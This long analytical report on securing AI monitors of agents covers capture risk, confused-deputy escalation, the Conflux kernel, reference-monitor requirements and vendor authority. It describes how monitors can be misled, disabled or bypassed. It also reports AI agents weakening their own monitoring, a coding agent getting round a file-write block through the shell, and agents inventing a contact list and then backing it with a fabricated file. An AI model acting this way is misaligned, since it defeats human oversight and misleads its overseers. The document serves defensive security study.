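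The result also depends on the agents' permissions staying the same. Owners may give agents wider permissions because a monitor exists, for instance by letting the payments agent pay larger invoices. If this multiplies the loss from each breach by ten, then with a 1% chance of capture the expected loss rises from $5,450 to $54,500, and the company would have done better with narrow permissions and no monitor. With these figures, the monitor is worth having only if the wider permissions multiply the loss by less than about nine.

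Approvers fall in between. Suppose an attacker who captures the monitor can cause the loss at only a fraction s of the agents, because each agent still has to propose something harmful. The limit on q becomes pc/(s−p(1−c)). With p and c as before, the limit is about 9% when s is one half and 23% when s is one fifth. When s is no larger than p, the attacker gains no more from capturing the monitor than from there being no monitor, so the monitor helps at any q below 100%.

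Many companies would otherwise have a person approve each action, rather than have no check. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If human approvers caught that share of breaches, and no attacker could capture them all at once, the limit for a modifier would fall from 4.5% to about 3.8%. Approvers this inattentive therefore raise the standard for the monitor only slightly, though attentive ones would raise it much more.

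### SolarWinds, Kaseya and Trivy

The three tools in the following attacks had wide access because they were used to monitor or manage other systems, though none was an AI monitor.

SolarWinds Orion monitors and manages the computers on an organisation's network. CISA explains that it typically uses many highly privileged accounts, so someone who compromises it can act wherever other systems trust those accounts. Attackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service put malicious code into versions of Orion that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through it. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on servers without internet access. The attackers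 were active at only a small proportion of the rest.

The US government counted at least nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies that had been hacked (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*). The attackers may have entered some of these organisations in other ways, since CISA found evidence of several.

The attackers therefore used less than 1% of the access that the downloads might have given them. The assumption that capture means the defender loses everything was far too pessimistic here about the number of victims, but less so about their value, because the attackers could choose their targets. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, from the US Congress's auditor, GAO, describes them as targeting a subset of high-value customers, mainly for espionage. They were also willing to prepare for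 a long time, and had been inside SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months before they tested their method in October 2019.

Kaseya VSA is a tool for managing computers remotely. Its main users are managed service providers, which look after other businesses' IT and use VSA to install software and automate tasks on customers' machines. According to *Kaseya VSA supply chain ransomware attack* (Merry, 2021), a connected device performs whatever task the VSA server requests "without question", which was probably one reason attackers chose it. On July 2, 2021, they exploited a flaw in VSA to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

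Kaseya counted fewer than 60 direct customers and fewer than 1,500 downstream businesses among the victims, according to The Record's *Kaseya*. Merry counted more than 70 service providers and more than 350 other organisations, so the two counts differ on the number of providers. Kaseya's upper figures imply about 25 downstream victims for each compromised customer.

Of the three tools, VSA is the closest to a monitor that can modify actions, because whoever controlled the server could start actions on the devices without waiting for any device to make a mistake. The response to the attack also disrupted customers. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* (2021) reports that Kaseya switched off its hosted servers and advised customers to switch off theirs, although it had no evidence that the attackers had reached any hosted customer. Kaseya began restoring service on July 11, so businesses that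 the attackers never touched lost the tool for about nine days. The expected-loss formula leaves out this disruption.

Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many organisations run it in build pipelines, the automated systems that test and package their code, and those pipelines often hold passwords and cloud keys. Aqua confirmed in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers published malicious versions of Trivy on March 19, 2026. These versions stole secrets before running the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua told users to treat every secret within reach of an affected pipeline as exposed. It contained the first attack in about three hours, but on March 22 it found that the attackers had regained access.

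The best-documented victim is the European Commission. CERT-EU's *European Commission cloud breach* (2026) concluded with high confidence that the attackers used Trivy to steal a cloud key on March 19. The key gave them control over other Commission accounts, but investigators found no sign that they had used it to enter them. The first alerts came five days later. By then the attackers had been able to copy data about websites hosted for up to 71 clients, 42 of them inside the Commission and at least 29 at other EU bodies. The stolen files totaled about 91.7 gigabytes compressed.

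The theft also spread to LiteLLM, a library and proxy server used with AI models. A LiteLLM pipeline automatically installed the malicious Trivy, and the attackers then released malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for only 40 minutes. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) attributes the figure in its title to the security firm CloudSEK, which describes it as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent verification.

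There is no comparable count for Trivy alone. An FBI official quoted in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain* (Otto, 2026) said that TeamPCP's malicious code had "potentially compromised more than a thousand organizations". Investigators estimated that the campaign, which included later attacks on other software, exposed more than 500,000 credentials. Australian police charged two alleged members of the group in August.

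The attackers in the Trivy case wanted the secrets stored around the scanner, not its verdicts. The per-action classifier with no credentials of its own may therefore still be worth capturing if it runs on a machine where other programs keep theirs. A classifier that runs on a separate server and receives only text would not have exposed those secrets in the same way.

The three attacks are good evidence of how much attackers can gain by capturing such tools. But they are well known because they succeeded, so they are poor evidence for q, and we can't use them to estimate how often attackers try and fail.

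### A threat model of human oversight

Ditz and colleagues, most of them at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, applied threat modelling, a standard security method, to people who oversee AI systems. In threat modelling, defenders map a system and then look for weaknesses as an attacker would. The team treated human oversight as if it were an IT application so that they could use the same steps.

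They first mapped how data flows between six parts: the users, the AI system, the human overseers, the overseers' own software, their superiors and an external advisory board. They marked each boundary between parties with different privileges, counting the right to intervene as a privilege. They then listed three ways in (the users' login, the overseers' login and the superiors' access) and three ways for information to get out.

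Securing oversight includes protecting the overseers' credentials and users' data, and maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability. According to earlier research, oversight is effective only if overseers understand the AI system, can influence it, control their own actions and have suitable intentions. An attacker can defeat oversight by removing any one of these conditions. For example, a bribe can corrupt the intentions of an overseer who has all the necessary knowledge and power.

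They analyzed the threats using STRIDE, a checklist named for the initials of its six categories. The right-hand column below applies each category to the shop's monitor.

| Category | Threat to human oversight | Counterpart in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker logs in with an overseer's stolen credentials | A forged verdict reaches the enforcement point |
| Tampering | Poisoned training data or hidden instructions change how the AI system behaves | Someone changes the monitor's model or instructions |
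| Repudiation | A bribed or coerced overseer performs a forbidden operation and hides the record | A captured monitor records a false reason for an approval |
| Information disclosure | An attacker reads the data passing between the AI system and its overseers | An attacker reads the customer records under review |
| Denial of service | A flood of traffic stops overseers from seeing the system or intervening | The monitor receives more requests than it can answer |
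| Elevation of privilege | The AI system gains rights like the overseers' and overrides their interventions | The payments agent gains the power to overrule the monitor |

They matched these threats with six kinds of defence: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about components, training for overseers, and red teaming, in which a friendly team attacks the system to find its flaws.

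One worked example is an AI system that helps doctors diagnose eye disease from retinal scans. The doctors oversee the system, and some can log in from outside the clinic. An attacker who tricks a doctor into revealing a password could reach the oversight software and the patients' scans. The scanner can also work in isolation, so an attack that disables the clinic's network could leave it running without effective oversight.

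Most of the categories also apply to AI monitors, but the human threats apply less directly. Nobody can bribe a language model or threaten its family. But wording that misleads one copy of a model may mislead every copy, while a bribe corrupts only the doctor who takes it. Replacing many overseers with one model therefore removes some kinds of attack and makes the remaining ones easier to repeat.

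Ditz and colleagues don't estimate how likely these attacks are or how much damage they would do, and recommend that organisations work this out for their own systems. Their list can help a company find ways an attacker might capture a monitor, but it doesn't provide a value for q. They also expect AI to help overseers by reducing complex behaviour to something a person can judge, but warn that this helper may itself become "a further viable target".

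## Privilege escalation through the monitor

Whoever controls a monitor can cause actions that they have no permission to take themselves. Security engineers call this privilege escalation. In ordinary software it usually means that a user or program gains rights it shouldn't have, such as an administrator's. The term is harder to define for AI agents, because they act on text from many people, any of whom can cause an action without logging in.

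Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, define privilege escalation by who influenced an action. They call any user or agent that can supply information a "principal". An action a that runs at time t escalates privilege if at least one principal u who influenced it lacks permission for it at that moment, meaning P_t(u, a) is false.

In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from a report that Ben wrote. Ben didn't request the update, but he influenced it because his report supplied the status. If Ben isn't authorized to update customer records, the update is a privilege escalation, even if the report is accurate and Ava is authorized to make the change.

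This definition ignores intent, so a program can apply it without deciding whether text is malicious. It also leaves out some attacks. If the shop's bookkeeper is allowed to pay suppliers and uses the payments agent to overpay a friend, that is fraud but not escalation, because the bookkeeper already had that permission.

### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its permissions on someone else's behalf while working exactly as designed. Hardy named this failure in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, using a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

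Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost the billing records.

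Hardy considers making the compiler check the file name, but finds a problem with each version of the check. The compiler can't refuse files in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It also can't refuse every file in its own directory, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever anyone added a sensitive file. He points out that the output code was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when Tymshare granted the licence.

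Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that licensed it, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some programs soon needed authority from more than two sources. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it, so that customers could only pass on access they already had.

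A monitor with the power to approve is in much the same position as the compiler. The shop's owner gives it authority over supplier payments, but the material it reviews comes from the agents and, through them, from customers and strangers. The enforcement point checks that an "allow" answer came from the monitor, much as the operating system checked the compiler's licence. Neither check covers the person who wanted the result. A monitor that runs on a language model is also easier to confuse than a compiler, because any text it reads may affect its answer.

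*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) describes the same failure between AI agents. An agent without permission for an action asks one that has it to take the action, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. Reid and colleagues, who wrote the framework at the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, consider language models particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever gives an instruction.

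The framework recommends narrowing authority each time a task passes from one agent to another. The shop's support agent can refund at most $200, so its requests to the payments agent should carry no more authority than it has itself. The framework also recommends checking authorisation again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. A language model that makes this check by rereading the same messages could easily repeat the first mistake, so a program that looks up permissions is a better choice.

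Reid and colleagues base both controls on the principle that output from another agent is not proof of authorisation. A monitor's approval should be treated the same way, because it shows that the monitor found no reason to object, not that the people behind the action were authorised to take it.

They also describe a variant in which an agent that isn't allowed to take an action, such as making a payment, creates another agent that is allowed to and gives it the task. A monitor that reviews only the original agent would review the creation of the second agent but not the payment.

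### What an attacker can exploit

Misleading the monitor is only one way to escalate privilege through it. The routes differ in whose permissions the harmful action uses, and therefore in what limits the damage.

| What the attacker exploits | Whose permission carries out the action | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's judgment | The supervised agent's | The agent's permissions, P_i, and for an approver what the agent proposes |
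| Other components' trust in its approval | The supervised agent's, or that of the component that trusts the approval | Any checks that still run after approval |
| A flaw in its software | The account that the monitor's program runs under | That account's privileges |
| Credentials it holds | The credential's owner | Whatever the credential opens, until someone revokes it |

Trust in the monitor's approval can make P_i larger than the owner realises. If the shop's deployment system skips its own tests whenever the monitor has approved a change, the deployment agent's permissions include deploying untested code, even if the written policy forbids it. Kubernetes avoids this by checking the requester's permissions before it calls admission controllers, so a webhook's approval cannot replace them. In Codex, by contrast, an approval lets an action run that the sandbox would otherwise block, so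 the approval serves as a permission for that one action.

A software flaw or a stolen credential can take the attacker outside P_i. The monitor's program may run under an account that can do things none of the agents can, such as reading every password on a server. An attacker who breaks into the program does not need its verdicts. Breaking into a program is also a common way to steal the credentials it holds, so an attacker can combine the two routes. Changing the monitor's settings can have the same effects, depending on who may configure it.

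### A forged invoice, step by step

An escalation can pass through several components without any of them exceeding its own permissions. In the following case, a stranger gets the online shop to pay a forged $48,000 invoice, even though the monitor is honest throughout.

| Step | Whose permission it uses | Check that should have refused |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger emails the invoice to the support address | The stranger's own, since anyone may write to the shop | None, because the shop has to accept email |
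| The support agent sends the invoice to the payments agent and asks it to pay | The support agent's permission to send messages | A rule in the message system that the support agent may not request supplier payments |
| The payments agent proposes the payment | The payments agent's permission to pay up to $50,000 | A lookup that finds no matching purchase order |
| The monitor approves the payment | The monitor's authority to approve | A requirement that someone who may authorise payments asked for this one |
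| The enforcement point sends the payment to the bank | The payments agent's credential | A check on everyone who influenced the payment |
| The bank transfers the money | The shop's authority over its account | A rule that the bank pays only registered suppliers |

Every permission in the middle column is genuine. The support agent is allowed to send messages, the payments agent is allowed to pay $48,000, and the monitor is allowed to approve the payment. The escalation happens when the payment runs, because the stranger, who has no permission to spend the shop's money, influenced it. An audit that checked whether each component stayed within its limits would find nothing wrong.

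Both the payments agent and the monitor are confused deputies in this case. The payments agent acts on a request from an agent that had no authority to make it. The monitor then approves a proposal that looks routine because it came from the payments agent and falls under the limit. If the enforcement point treats that approval as final, the shop has no checks of its own left.

The purchase order lookup and the bank's rule are the most reliable checks in the table because neither requires interpreting the invoice. The monitor's check is weaker if the monitor has to infer from the conversation who asked for the payment.

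### Flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, ingress-nginx and Kyverno

Antivirus software has to open files that may be hostile, and it runs with extensive privileges so that it can inspect and remove them. In May 2017, Google's Project Zero team found a memory error, CVE-2017-0290, in the engine that scans files for Windows Defender and other Microsoft products. Microsoft (2017) warned that an attacker could exploit the error when the engine scanned a specially crafted file, then run code under LocalSystem, one of the most powerful accounts on a Windows computer, and take control of the machine.

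INCIBE's *CVE-2017-0290* (2017), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 on version 3 of the standard CVSS scale and 9.3 on version 2. Microsoft issued an emergency update on the day of its warning, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability*. The flaw meant that a dangerous file gained more power from the scanner meant to protect the computer than it would have gained if a user with limited rights had opened it.

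The same engine had similar problems nine years later. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in how the engine resolved links before it accessed files. An attacker with limited access to a computer could use it to gain SYSTEM privileges, the same level as in 2017. This resembles Hardy's story because a privileged program reached the wrong file by following a reference that someone else could influence. NIST records that CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on May 20, 2026. The update that fixed it also fixed another memory error that could let an attacker run code over a network, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45584* (2026) rates at 8.1.

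A flaw in ingress-nginx is more directly relevant to monitors because it was in an admission controller. Ingress-nginx directs traffic from outside a Kubernetes cluster to the programs inside it. Its validating admission controller tests proposed traffic settings and can refuse bad ones before they take effect. Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025) describes how attackers could inject their own settings through this controller.

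Exploiting related flaws in ingress-nginx normally required permission to create traffic settings, which Kubernetes calls "a fairly privileged action". The controller removed that requirement, so anything on the cluster's internal network had a good chance of taking over the cluster without credentials. The takeover was possible because ingress-nginx could, by default, read every secret in the cluster.

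*IngressNightmare*, by Wiz, the security company that discovered the flaw, rates its severity at 9.8. Wiz estimated that about 43% of cloud environments were vulnerable and found more than 6,500 clusters, including some at Fortune 500 companies, that exposed the controller to the public internet. Wiz sells protection against such flaws, but its estimate is consistent with Kubernetes' figure that over 40% of clusters used ingress-nginx.

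Wiz got around three proposed fixes, and the maintainers eventually removed the configuration test from the controller. Kubernetes recommended that owners who couldn't update immediately switch the controller off temporarily, because going without its check was safer than running it.

The earlier calculation for a veto-only monitor assumed that an attacker who captures it gains control only of its verdicts. The ingress-nginx controller could only refuse settings, yet capturing it could give an attacker the whole cluster. A veto-only monitor is therefore a safe choice only if its program also has few privileges. Wiz was surprised that ingress-nginx lacked such restrictions.

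Kyverno, a product that enforces an organisation's rules on Kubernetes clusters, had a flaw in 2026 that fits Hardy's pattern even more closely. Teams that share a cluster often have separate areas called namespaces. MITRE's *Kyverno Cross-Namespace Privilege Escalation via Policy apiCall* (2026) explains that a user allowed to write policies for one namespace could make Kyverno send requests under its own identity to other parts of the cluster. Depending on Kyverno's permissions, the user could read other teams' secrets or create policies for the entire cluster. MITRE lists the severity as 10 out of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2026-22039* (2026) lists it as 9.9.

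Kyverno's developers released a fix in January, but it covered only one of the features with this weakness. OSV's *CVE-2026-41068* (2026) describes another feature that still let a namespace administrator read other teams' configuration data through Kyverno's privileged account. GitLab's *GHSA-fmqp-4wfc-w3v7* (2026) calls a related flaw "a classic Confused Deputy problem". According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41323* (2026), Kyverno could also leak its access token to outside servers, and a thief could use the token to take over the cluster.

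None of these flaws involved a language model, but an AI monitor can have the same kinds of flaws. Making the model harder to mislead would not fix a flaw in the code that opens a file before the model reads it.

### How Conflux tracks influence

Even a monitor with perfect software and excellent judgment can't always recognise an escalation from the text it receives. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove this with two cases whose text is identical word for word, but only in one did the person who wrote the document have permission for the action it led to. A check that receives only the text and the user's request must treat both cases the same way, so it either allows an escalation or blocks a legitimate action. Adding randomness wouldn't help, because the check would still approve both cases equally often. A smarter model wouldn't help either, because its input would still not include who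 wrote the document.

Conflux therefore keeps a record of authorship outside the model. For each item an agent reads, the record lists the principals who contributed to it. Before an action runs, a small program called the kernel collects everyone whose information reached the action and looks them up in the organisation's existing permission system. It allows the action only if all of them have permission. After an agent has read material from Ava and Ben, the actions it may take are

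P_Ava ∩ P_Ben

For example, if Ava may update records and issue refunds, while Ben may update records and view salaries, an agent that has read material from both may only update records. Reading material from another person can reduce the agent's permissions but can't add to them. If there is no record of who wrote something, the kernel blocks the action.

In the shop, the list for the $48,000 payment would include the stranger's name, and the kernel would refuse the payment. The kernel doesn't read the invoice, so the quality of the forgery wouldn't matter.

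The record of who wrote a text has to stay with the text when it is copied. If Ava pastes a stranger's text into a new document and the record lists only Ava as the author, it no longer shows that the stranger wrote it. Agents can easily lose track of where information came from even without an attacker, as an incident in Reid and colleagues' framework shows. In AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Asked to look it up, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it wasn't real.

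Conflux also ties each decision to a particular action. The kernel issues a certificate that covers the action, the list of principals and the current version of the permission rules. The system checks the certificate again just before the action runs, and the action fails if Ava has lost her permission by then. The certificates would not stop an attacker who could rewrite both the action and its certificate.

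Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that this design prevents escalation under five assumptions:

- Every action that affects the outside world goes through the kernel.
- The record includes everyone who influenced the action.
- The software applies the permission rule correctly.
- The action that runs is the one the kernel checked, under permissions that are still current.
- The list of principals is known and contains at least one name.

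They consider the accuracy of the record the most contestable of these.

#### Genuine invoices

The rule would also block much of the shop's ordinary business. A genuine supplier has no permission to spend the shop's money, so paying its invoice counts as escalation. The owner could solve this by giving registered suppliers permission to trigger payments. The shop would then pay genuine invoices and reject the stranger's, as long as it could verify who sent each one.

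However, a registered supplier who inflated an invoice would no longer be escalating privilege. Conflux's proof covers the kind of action, not the amount or the recipient, so a separate check would have to catch the overcharge. This is a weakness in the definition for any agent whose job is to act on outsiders' requests, such as a payments agent. The definition works better when outsiders supply background material that should never lead to the action.

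Changing the order of the work can help. If the payments agent pays from the shop's own purchase orders before it opens the day's invoices, suppliers can't use those invoices to influence the payments. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. It can't help when a single action needs information from two people and one of them lacks permission for that action.

#### Tests

One test compared three ways of deciding whose permission an action needs. It used 351 small artificial scenarios with no language model. The task could be completed securely in 208 scenarios and could not in 95, and the other 48 were open to escalation.

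| Whose permission the action needs | Average number of principals counted | Secure tasks completed | Escalations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who asked | 1.00 | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the material | 8.62 | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 3.08 | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The bottom row is zero by definition, because escalation is impossible if the record lists exactly who contributed and the kernel requires permission from each of them. The middle row is more informative. When the record shows only who could have written something, the kernel blocks 35 of the 208 secure tasks, or about 17%. A company whose agents share logins or edit common files without recording who changed what would probably be closer to the middle row than the bottom one. Its share of blocked tasks could be higher or lower than 17%, since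 the scenarios were not drawn from a real company's work.

A separate test used tasks in which an agent's action starts another run. Of 20 tasks, 12 depended on what the later run would do. An evaluator could not confirm that any of these 12 were safe without examining the later run's code. When it examined the code, it found that 7 were safe and 5 contained an unsafe path. The researchers had created these unsafe paths by using a deliberately faulty defence. The result supports Reid and colleagues' concern about agents that start other agents, but the test did not measure how often real agents cause harm in this way.

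There is much less evidence from working agents. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran Conflux on AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests, but those runs only read data and had no outside effects, so they can't show whether Conflux stops harmful actions or how much useful work it blocks. The proof also doesn't model agents that delegate to, observe or collude with one another, as the shop's agents and monitor do.

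#### A captured monitor

Conflux's record can miss the influence of a captured monitor. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker-controlled gateway that delivers a harmless message from a trusted person but holds back a conflicting message from somebody else. The record lists the author of the delivered message but not the gateway, so the attacker influences the action without being recorded. The proof doesn't apply here. A monitor that removes suspicious messages, as the one in *ORBIT* does, would become such a gateway if an attacker captured it.

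Adding the monitor to the list would make the kernel block any action the monitor lacked permission for, because a monitor that filters every agent's messages influences every action. The owner would therefore have to give the monitor the combined permissions of all three agents, and the kernel would then allow an attacker to act through it.

A monitor that only refuses finished proposals fits the design better. Conflux already combines the kernel with separate checks on, for example, consent and the details of an action. Any of these checks can block an action, but none can grant a permission. The proof does not cover a compromised check. But if the monitor were one of these checks and an attacker made it always answer "allow", the kernel would still refuse the forged invoice, because the stranger would still be on the list.

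## Who may change or switch off the monitor

Conflux's kernel refuses the forged invoice only while it is running and its permission rules are intact. As with any monitor, someone can edit those rules and someone can shut the program down. An attacker who takes over one of those people's accounts can do the same without having to fool the monitor.

An attacker whose account can replace the program of the shop's modifier can cause any action that any of the three agents is allowed to take. An attacker whose account can only switch the modifier off gains less, because the agents still choose their own actions, although they run without a check if the shop has set them up to carry on without one.

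### Where the authority lies

| Authority over the monitor | What an attacker could do with it in the shop |
|---|---|
| Policy text | Exempt payments under $50,000 from review |
| Alert recipients | Send warnings about forged invoices to a mailbox nobody reads |
| Code and model updates | Install a monitor that gives the attacker's verdicts |
| The monitor's credentials | Issue verdicts in the monitor's name |
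| Settings that decide which agents come under review | Add a new payments agent that the monitor never sees |

Changing the alert recipients completely disables a monitor that only reports, even though it looks like the mildest of these changes, and the monitor's own records still show it working normally. An agent outside the monitor's reach is also hard to spot, because the monitor issues no verdicts about it that could look wrong. The shop could find such an agent by comparing the monitor's list of agents with the bank's list of credentials that can make payments.

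The risk also grows with the number of people who have this authority. Suppose five people can each replace the monitor's code, and attackers have a 1% chance per year of taking over each person's account. If those chances are independent, attackers have a 4.9% chance per year of taking over at least one account. That is above the 4.5% limit in the earlier example of a modifier, so this monitor would do more harm than good even if nobody ever misled it.

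### Anderson's three requirements

The US Air Force faced a similar problem in 1972, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A legitimate user might write a program that took over the operating system, which enforced all the security rules. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) warned that concentrating data and control in one place made computers "a uniquely attractive target".

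The proposed defence was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- **It must always be invoked.** If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- **It must be tamperproof.** If someone can alter it, nobody can rely on its decisions.
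- **It must be small enough to verify.** Unless people can analyse and test it completely, they can't know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory, but suspended the check while the operating system did work for the program. Either the check was not always invoked, or the whole operating system counted as part of it, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions the operating system was too large to verify.

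The tamperproof requirement in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) covers changes to the monitor made by hand as well as by a program. In the study, the protected core would probably also include the programs that maintain the list of permissions. The page where the shop's owner edits the monitor's policy therefore needs as much protection as the monitor itself.

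### Testing a language model against the requirements

A language model can meet the first requirement if the surrounding software sends it every action. Codex does not send its reviewer the actions that the sandbox allows. By Anderson's reasoning, this makes the sandbox part of the security apparatus, so it must also be tamperproof and verifiable.

The owner can partly meet the second requirement, protection from tampering, by keeping the model and its instructions on a server that the agents can't write to. Misleading text in the monitor's input isn't strictly tampering, because it doesn't alter the model, but it can change a verdict as effectively as an edit to the policy. An ordinary reference monitor also reads requests from untrusted programs, but its designers can work out in advance how it will answer each one.

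A language model can't meet the third requirement as stated, because it has billions of parameters and nobody can trace how they will combine to produce a verdict on every possible input. A smaller model or better proof-writing tools wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a proof of correctness also needs an exact definition of a correct verdict. "Refuse forged invoices" is not exact enough, since a forged invoice can contain the same words as a genuine one.

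Testing can't fill the gap either. Anderson points out that a system's security is still unknown after a "tiger team" has attacked it to look for flaws and found none. By that standard, the failed prompt injection attempts against Claude Code are encouraging but don't verify its check.

The enforcement point around the model could come much closer. For the shop's payments, a short program could confirm that the monitor approved the exact payment, check the amount and payee against fixed limits, and refuse any payment that fails either test. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites seL4, a small operating system core that researchers have proved correct, as evidence that real software can meet the third requirement.

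A proof could show that the enforcement point never releases a payment above $50,000, whatever the model outputs, but not that the shop owed the money. The guarantee would depend on the hardware and software that the enforcement point runs on, and on whoever is allowed to raise the limit.

### Coding agents compared with operating systems

Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level for running code, and operating systems normally reserve it for their core. Li and colleagues argue that coding agents in effect run everything at ring 0, because whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the person using it. They looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks to see which protections agents lack.

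They found that 11 had carried over essentially unchanged and 65 were missing. Another 26 existed but depended on the model's cooperation or on a check the agent could bypass. The remaining 14 worked differently in agents. These counts are at best a rough guide to danger, since a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege boundary.

Most of the verdicts rest on reading documentation and reasoning about the designs. The researchers also tested 25 mechanisms by running experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent), all connected to the same OpenAI model. Sixteen results matched the analysis, seven refined it, and two each changed a verdict from "missing" to partly present.

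Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but the agent could still make them with a shell command. It did so in all five runs with a real model, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. With approval prompts off, as some users leave them, each of the three agents could also write to its own settings file. The experiment didn't test whether the new settings would then take effect. Helper agents had the same write access as the agent that started them in all 45 runs.

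**Credentials.** A program could read access keys and other secrets belonging to the same user's other programs. When asked to read a secret, Codex's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's agent hid it every time. The software around the model didn't block the read in any of the three tools, so only the model's behaviour protected the secret. A monitor that keeps its credentials under the same account as the agent it supervises therefore has little protection from that agent.

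Claude Code's check and Codex's reviewer, the two monitors, both read the text of the action, which the agent wrote. Codex's reviewer also received the agent's justification and tool output, and Codex stored the verdict in a file the agent could write to. Li and colleagues conclude that the monitor "sits in the same trust domain as the party it judges". They did not try to mislead either monitor, so the experiments show that the monitors are exposed to attack, but not how often an attack would succeed.

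Developers have also encountered this problem outside the laboratory. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents doing routine work had enough access to weaken their own monitoring. OpenAI is making its monitoring harder for models to disable and developing tests of whether they tend to evade it, but does not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. Removing the agents' access is more dependable because it works whatever the explanation.

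### The vendor's authority

The shop may still depend on the company that supplies the monitor's model, even if it controls every account on its own servers. Anderson warned that when a manufacturer maintains a system's software, customers can't rule out a "trap door", a hidden way around the controls.

Some vendors also operate the monitor. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that checks agents built on OpenAI's models and can stop a conversation. Customers can choose where the alerts go, but OpenAI's API gives them no general way to resume a stopped conversation. The vendor can therefore halt an agent, but it can't approve each action in advance because the check runs alongside the agent, and an action may finish before the service stops the conversation.

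In 2026, two US courts considered a vendor's authority over its models. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations.

A vendor's authority can differ greatly between two versions of the same product. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Cloud providers and the department had to test a new version first, and it then had to replace the old one entirely. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but Anthropic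 couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. The commercial version of Claude had safeguards that could sometimes intervene.

The government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It later cited the risk that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" update. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin found no articulable basis to suspect such sabotage and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates.

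On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

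The appeals ruling didn't overturn the August decision, which concerned a law about what an "adversary" might do. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

The legal dispute was mostly about motive and the wording of the laws, but it was partly about verification. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who was in the majority, calling the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. A customer who could fully verify each new model wouldn't have to trust its vendor. Tests before deployment reduce the need for trust, but they can't rule out behaviour that appears only in untested situations.

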